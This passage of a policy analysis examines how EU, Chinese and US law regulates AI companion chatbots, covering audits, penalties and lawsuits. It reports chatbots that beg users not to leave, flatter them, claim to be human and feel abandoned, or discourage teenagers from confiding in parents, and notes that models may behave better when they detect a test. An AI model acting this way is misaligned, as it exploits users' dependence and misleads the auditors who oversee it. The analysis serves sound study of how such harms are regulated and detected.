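2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
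3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique, but only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

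Suppose a companion chatbot begs a man not to log off, and he stays. The begging is arguably manipulative, and he had meant to leave, so the first three conditions may be met. The fourth, significant harm, is harder to meet. In the farewell experiment, even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than two minutes on average, which is not significant harm. The Act's preamble counts harm that accumulates, and an authority need not show that the company intended any harm. A year of lost sleep could qualify, but the authority would have to connect it to the chatbot's conduct, and the long-term studies can't yet separate the effects of companions from the loneliness that leads people to them.

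The ban on manipulation better fits a companion that talks a man into handing over his savings or cutting off his children. The ban on exploiting vulnerability also leaves loneliness off its list, and the preamble's examples of a social situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. An isolated man of 85 might be covered because of his age, but one of 45 probably would not be.

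### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add new duties for digital services. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

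Its most useful change for companion users is a lower threshold. Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", without requiring proof of significant harm. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service also counts as a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. A consumer authority could then challenge the begging farewell simply because it manipulated the man's decision to stay. The company might reply that a chatbot's words are not part of the interface, but that would be a weak argument for an app that consists almost entirely of conversation.

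The proposal also describes vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act, including "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement could meet that test at any age.

A second set of rules deals with features that keep people using a product. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Brussels Times gives endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage extra purchases as examples (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Commission's separate KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the US bill of that name, are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A companion app could add a similar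 off switch for login streaks, but a switch for flattery would be harder to define because the flattery is spread through every reply.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The objection is especially strong for companions because the people who most need to switch off features that foster dependence may be the least inclined to look for the setting. Turning these features off by default would help more.

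Neither approach removes the reason companies build these features. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, makes the same argument about OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to put advertising on ChatGPT, since an assistant that earns money from advertising gains more from long conversations. The proposal would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as a user's health or religion. However, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising leaves it out.

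### Italy's fine on Replika

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective age checks, although the company said it excluded minors.

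The Garante had first blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. But the fine was not based on a finding that Replika made anyone dependent. The GDPR can require a company to justify storing what a user confides, but a company that did so properly, and explained it clearly, could still design a companion that acts hurt when the user leaves.

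### What developers tell their models about adults

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, a user who only wants working code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping the person find other sources. Anthropic does not want Claude to flatter users or try to increase engagement. It wants people to return to Claude because it benefits them, as a good friend would, and not because they feel compelled to.

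In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec about users' real-world ties. Under this section, models should support a user's connections with other people, even if the user sees the model as a companion, and should avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so a business that builds a companion on its models is not supposed to be able to override it.

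OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because a grader can look for isolating language in a reply. Anthropic's test leaves more room for an adult who has thought about his reliance and wants to keep it. But Claude has to guess what he would endorse on reflection from messages he may write when he is in no state to reflect. Both documents also deal with the model's behavior, so a company could follow either one closely and still send notifications that bring users back.

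OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, and reported the results in the October 2025 post that estimated how many users were unusually attached to ChatGPT. An automated grader judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies compliant with OpenAI's standard, up from 50% for the previous version. Mental health experts who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies.

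The two results use different baselines, so they can't be compared directly, but the experts seem to have been stricter than the automated grader. Both results measure replies, so to learn whether the change made users less dependent, OpenAI would have to follow the same people over time and ask about their lives away from ChatGPT. Later models have replaced the one OpenAI tested. Anthropic's constitution contains no equivalent score.

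### A ban on deceptive human-like design

The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, wants to take some of these choices away from companies. In April 2026 it convened experts in law, technology and philosophy. *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, which presents their conclusions, sets out five mandates for AI. The first would prohibit "dangerous and deceptive anthropomorphic designs" so that human relationships can remain people's main source of connection. The other four concern independent thinking, mental privacy, identity and work. The group also argues that AI companies owe the public a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

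For adults, a ban on human-like design would be a large change, comparable to extending California's ban on claims of feeling to everyone. Its effect would depend heavily on how "deceptive" is defined. When a companion says "I missed you", its developer has no good grounds for the claim, but a user who knows he is talking to software may take it as fiction. The posts by young people on Reddit suggest that attachment can grow even when users aren't deceived, so a ban limited to deception could fail to prevent much of the dependence.

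The mental privacy mandate against AI that monitors or steers people's emotional states conflicts with one way of protecting users, which is to detect dependence as it develops. An operator can't do this without monitoring something about users' emotions or behaviour. China's draft put detection first. Removing the risky design for everybody would be more consistent with the Center's mandates. This requires no surveillance, but it also affects users who were never at risk.

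### An isolated adult who likes his companion

Suppose the widower from the earlier example, who confides only in a chatbot, is 70 and his old friends have died or moved away. He spends two hours every evening talking to the chatbot, and he has told it the story of his marriage. He understands that it is software, and he says it has made his life better.

There is a strong case for leaving him alone. He knows his own evenings better than a regulator does, and he bears most of the risk. The trials found that companions can bring short-term relief, and Elizabeth Dunn thought isolated older people might benefit more than the students in her study. Taking the companion away would deprive him of something now, and nobody has shown that doing so benefits people like him.

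VanderWeele, who works on Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, nevertheless argues in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?* that developers should stop making relational chatbots altogether. VanderWeele argues that they leave people with less time and motivation to meet others in person, and that because they are always agreeable, people come to expect too much of friends and partners. The first argument has less force for a man with few people left to meet, though the companion could weaken his motive to join a club. VanderWeele also thinks these chatbots alter the wider social environment, which is a reason to restrict them even if each user is content. But under such a restriction, the loneliest people would give up the most for everyone else's benefit.

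The opposing case starts with the possibility that he never decided to replace anyone. Shi and colleagues argue that people often begin getting emotional support from AI while using it for something else. He may have asked for help with a pension form and mentioned his wife. A company may then have tuned the chatbot to keep him using it. In the trial that varied a chatbot's warmth, some people came to want it more while liking it less, so his return every evening is weak evidence that the chatbot does him good. His statement that his life is better is stronger evidence, but he can't know how the year would have gone without the app.

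If taken too far, this argument would discredit almost any preference, since friends, families and churches also shape what people want. But a company can profit from his attachment to the companion and adjust the replies that produce it. That is a good reason to restrict the adjustments, but a weaker one to forbid the friendship. He chose someone to talk to but probably didn't choose to feel guilty about leaving at bedtime, so a rule against obstructing his exit wouldn't take away anything he asked for.

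Shi and colleagues also propose separating emotional support from engagement metrics, so that companies stop rewarding models for longer or more frequent emotional conversations. This would take away nothing he values. They would have chatbots tell users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, which might have helped him at the start but would be a minor nuisance now. They also suggest regular prompts to share worries with a friend or relative. These could be painful for a man who has outlived most of his friends, unless the chatbot could suggest somewhere to meet new ones.

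The proposed cap on memory between emotional conversations would hurt him much more. The companion might greet him each evening without knowing that his wife had died. The month-long trial found that memory had little effect on attachment, so the evidence is too weak to justify imposing the cap on an adult who wants to be remembered. An operator could leave memory off until he turned it on, explain what it stores, and let him change his mind later.

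Claims of love are a harder case because an adult can reasonably want that fiction. He may enjoy hearing that the companion missed him, as he might enjoy a sentimental film. A workable compromise would keep such claims off by default and let adults turn them on in the settings, but never in the middle of a goodbye. A company could still push users to turn them on, so the rule would also have to limit how companies advertise the option.

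辛 (2026) compares American laws with China's draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. In 辛's account, the American approach lets users decide what form such relationships take and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach treats the user as vulnerable and the relationship as society's concern. The widower's case shows a difficulty with each. American law would do little if his companion began to make him feel guilty for leaving. China's draft would have forbidden a chatbot to play any of his relatives, including his late wife, even if he wanted the imitation and understood what it was. The final measures dropped that ban, but he is still expected to name an emergency contact, and he may have nobody to name.

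## Audits, lawsuits and penalties

California's SB 1119 requires operators to look for failures such as a companion chatbot telling a 14-year-old that it missed her, and requires larger operators to hire auditors to check their work. It does so because normally nobody else sees such a message, and the child may not complain if she enjoyed it. Elsewhere, enforcement depends mostly on complaints, investigations and lawsuits.

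### From risk assessment to audit

From July 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. The text on GovBuddy lists the harms to consider: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. Emotional dependence is not listed, so an operator would have to assess it only if it amounted to severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". That standard probably excludes the mild early signs of dependence that the trials measured.

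The assessment must summarise the results, describe the method, and cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) that the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. The operator must also take and document reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it does it. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or extra training that makes the chatbot warmer could each require a new assessment. That would be sensible given what the trial on warmth found. But the operator is the first to decide whether an update is substantial, and it has a reason to call many updates minor. A chatbot released before July 2027 apparently needs no assessment until its operator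 changes it, though operators rarely leave popular chatbots unchanged for long.

The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the operator identifies minors, prevents and responds to harm, limits advertising and applies the conduct rules.

The operator must get an independent audit of the chatbot by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out later, and then every two years. It must also get an extra audit before making a substantial modification that would increase the risk to children. Auditors may see all the documents they reasonably need, but the operator can restrict note-taking and copying, or require them to read the documents on its premises.

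SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The shorter one applies if AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, so the shorter version will probably apply. It leaves out the longer version's rules on auditors' independence, a subject the registry's standards cover. It also leaves out the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

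Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year need no audit, but they still have to assess risks and follow the conduct rules. The threshold probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, whose operators are much smaller than Google or OpenAI. The farewell study found manipulative replies in five such apps, and quite possibly none of the five will need an audit before 2032.

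### What the public will see

| Document | Attorney general | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No automatic access | No access |
| Child safety policy | Published | Published |
| Full audit report | On request, for cause, with some redactions | No access |
| Audit summary | Within 30 business days | High-level version within 90 days |

A senior officer of the company must attest that the attorney general's summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general must keep any full report confidential, although the state may use it to enforce the law. The legislature said it required this secrecy to protect companies' proprietary information.

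An earlier version of the bill would have required annual risk assessments and annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The attorney general would have published a yearly report on compliance rates and deficiencies, and qualified researchers could have applied to study anonymised audit data. The final law contains none of these provisions, although Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) still describes California's assessments as annual and published.

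Researcher access is the most serious loss. Parents may learn from a summary that an operator followed its own policy on emotional reliance, but not whether fewer teenagers became dependent. Independent researchers could have looked for signs of that across several companies.

Operators must let anyone report an incident to them, and the attorney general must open a complaints channel by 2028. New York's 2026 law also creates a complaints website. A parent who finds a sexual message will know what to report, but a child's gradual withdrawal from friends is harder to describe as an incident.

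### How an auditor could test for dependence

SB 1119 requires auditors to describe the operator's policies and practices, including the operator's tests of its own safeguards, but does not tell them to talk to the chatbot. Brinsa reads the law as requiring evidence of how the product behaves with a child, but an auditor could apparently comply by checking the operator's records. The law requires only one test with real children. Every two years from 2028, operators must check that samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

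A more thorough auditor could use a language model to simulate teenagers, such as a girl who has quarrelled with her friends and a boy who is trying to use the app less. Each would open a minor's account and talk to the companion over several days. At set points they would send messages like "you're the only one who gets me" or "I should go to bed" to see whether the chatbot encourages dependence.

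The conversations need to be long because, as Brinsa points out, a chatbot can foster dependence over a hundred exchanges through its tone, memory and constant agreement without any one reply looking wrong. A second model could grade each reply against the conduct clauses, and people could grade a sample to check the model's work. They would also need to judge each conversation as a whole, for instance by asking whether the chatbot ever encouraged the girl to make up with her friends. Running the same scripts on the previous version of the chatbot would show whether an update had made it worse.

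Conversation length also matters for rules that a single sentence can break. Suppose a chatbot claims to have feelings in one reply out of every 1,000, independently of its other replies. It would pass 99.9% of single-reply tests, yet about 18% of conversations with 200 replies would include at least one such claim. An auditor needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least once a fault that appears in one conversation out of 1,000. Auditors can afford to run that many by using simulated users.

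The farewell study and OpenAI's tests on emotional reliance, both from 2025, are early examples of this approach. The farewell study allowed direct comparison between apps, but its conversations were very short and its simulated user was not presented as a child. OpenAI chose the conversations and the standard for its own tests.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and said in October 2026 that some of its protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version.

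Even a well-designed test with a simulated teenager can show only that a chatbot does things that may cause dependence, not that it has made anyone dependent, because a simulated teenager can't become attached. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published benchmark, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with real users. Auditors can keep their scripts secret, but the best check is to review a sample of real conversations, and that requires letting strangers read what children said in confidence.

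### What a violation can cost

The table compares the main remedies in California and New York. The figure for New York's first companion law comes from ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, and the figure for New York's 2026 law comes from Bot Mutiny.

| Law | Civil penalty (maximum) | Private suits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | None in the chatbot provisions described by the committee | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
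| California SB 1119 | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Actual damages for a harmed child |
| New York's first law | $15,000 per day | Enforcement by the attorney general |
| New York's 2026 law | $25,000 per violation | Enforcement by the attorney general |

If an operator in California negligently lets its companion express romantic interest in 10,000 children, the maximum penalty is $50 million, or $5,000 per child. If the violation was intentional, the maximum is $150 million, which is 30% of a year's revenue for a company only just large enough to need an audit. A court can award less, but it can also add penalties for other violations.

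SB 1119 does not define "affected child", though much depends on the definition. An operator might count only the children who received the romantic messages, while a prosecutor might include every child who used a chatbot without adequate safeguards.

In New York, the size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $250 million if each of the 10,000 children counted as one violation, but $25,000 if offering one unsafe feature counted as a single violation. Under the state's first law, a violation lasting 100 days could cost $1.5 million, regardless of how many users the app had. Levy reports that penalties under the 2026 law could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

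SB 1119 lets a harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue over violations of the conduct rules, the default settings, the crisis protocol and some other safeguards. This right does not cover missing audits. A claim for emotional harm requires "serious emotional distress", and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. A girl who drifted away from her friends but felt content with her AI companion would probably have no claim. If she were in serious distress, she would still have to show that the violation caused it, and the research provides little evidence for that.

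The April version would also have allowed punitive damages, which a company pays as punishment on top of compensation for the harm it caused. SB 1119 does not replace existing law, so families can still bring other claims. Adults must rely on SB 243, which guarantees an injured person who wins a lawsuit at least $1,000 per violation.

Some private plaintiffs have sued under wiretap laws, arguing that a company needs consent before its chatbot records or analyses a conversation. *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, counts 30 such cases in 2025, up from 2 in 2021. The defendants included dental practices, insurers and universities. Companion operators could face the same claim. They could avoid it by getting proper consent, but that would not make users less dependent on their chatbots.

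### How states use consumer law

States can act against chatbots without a chatbot law because their consumer protection laws already forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to the leading developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorneys general described human-like design and manipulating users to increase retention as "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's choices. In one reported example, a chatbot tried to get children to spend more time with it by telling them it was human and felt abandoned.

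Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template other states can adapt to their own consumer, privacy and children's laws. In June, Florida brought what its attorney general called the first state-led suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). The complaint alleges that minors have become "addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion" (quoted in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

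New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation of OpenAI. New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, and on activities involving minors and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Those records could show whether OpenAI kept changes to ChatGPT because they brought users back, which outsiders have struggled to establish.

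The largest group of suits came on 14 October 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws and creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, that this won users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents or friends.

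The states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. The suits also cover OpenAI's rogue AI agents, which have little to do with companionship. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is safer. When Levy mentioned the suits in late October, they were two weeks old and no ruling had been reported.

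A state can win a consumer protection case by proving that a company misled people about safety, without proving that its product made anyone dependent. But the company might respond by advertising more carefully and leaving the product unchanged. A settlement can also require changes to the product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settling claims by nearly every state.

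The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered companion operators to provide information that could support a case, but the orders are not findings that any company broke the law.

### Whether a chatbot is speech or a product

Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. If courts agree, a state will have to justify many of its conduct rules under a demanding standard. Families can argue that the app is a product, like a car or a toy, which would let them sue over a defective design under ordinary product liability law, even in a state with no chatbot statute.

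The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

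The judge's distinction between a chatbot's design and what it says is hard to apply to dependence. Notifications and missing age checks are clearly design. "I missed you" is something a chatbot says, but a company can make it more or less likely through training, so a lawyer could plausibly treat it as either.

OpenAI is contesting the same questions in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These cases are about help with planning violence, but a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would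 also matter to families who sue over companions.

No court has tested SB 1119's conduct rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill's notices and advertising limits would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. States have more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech, and may generally require businesses to disclose plain facts. The committee did not analyse the bans on flattery and claims of sentience, which would be harder to defend as limits on advertising because they restrict ordinary conversation.

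Vague wording adds to the risk. Courts have blocked parts of another California law on children's online services, partly for vagueness. The committee thought SB 1119's advertising rules avoided that problem because they were clear prohibitions. "Excessive praise" is less clear, as is New York's "flattery". SB 1119 allows the rest of its provisions to stand if a court strikes one down.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

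In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides them. Baker Botts points out that only Congress or a federal court, not an executive order, can override a state law. Earlier that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

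Baker Botts thinks the order's exemption for child safety will probably protect the core of most state chatbot laws. Rules that also cover adults are more open to challenge. For example, a state could use the exemption to defend a ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings when talking to children, but not when talking to adults.

The White House has also put direct pressure on states, writing to Utah legislators in February 2026 that a bill on AI transparency was "unfixable". Attorneys general from 36 states had already warned Congress against overriding state AI laws. In late October, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, while Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.
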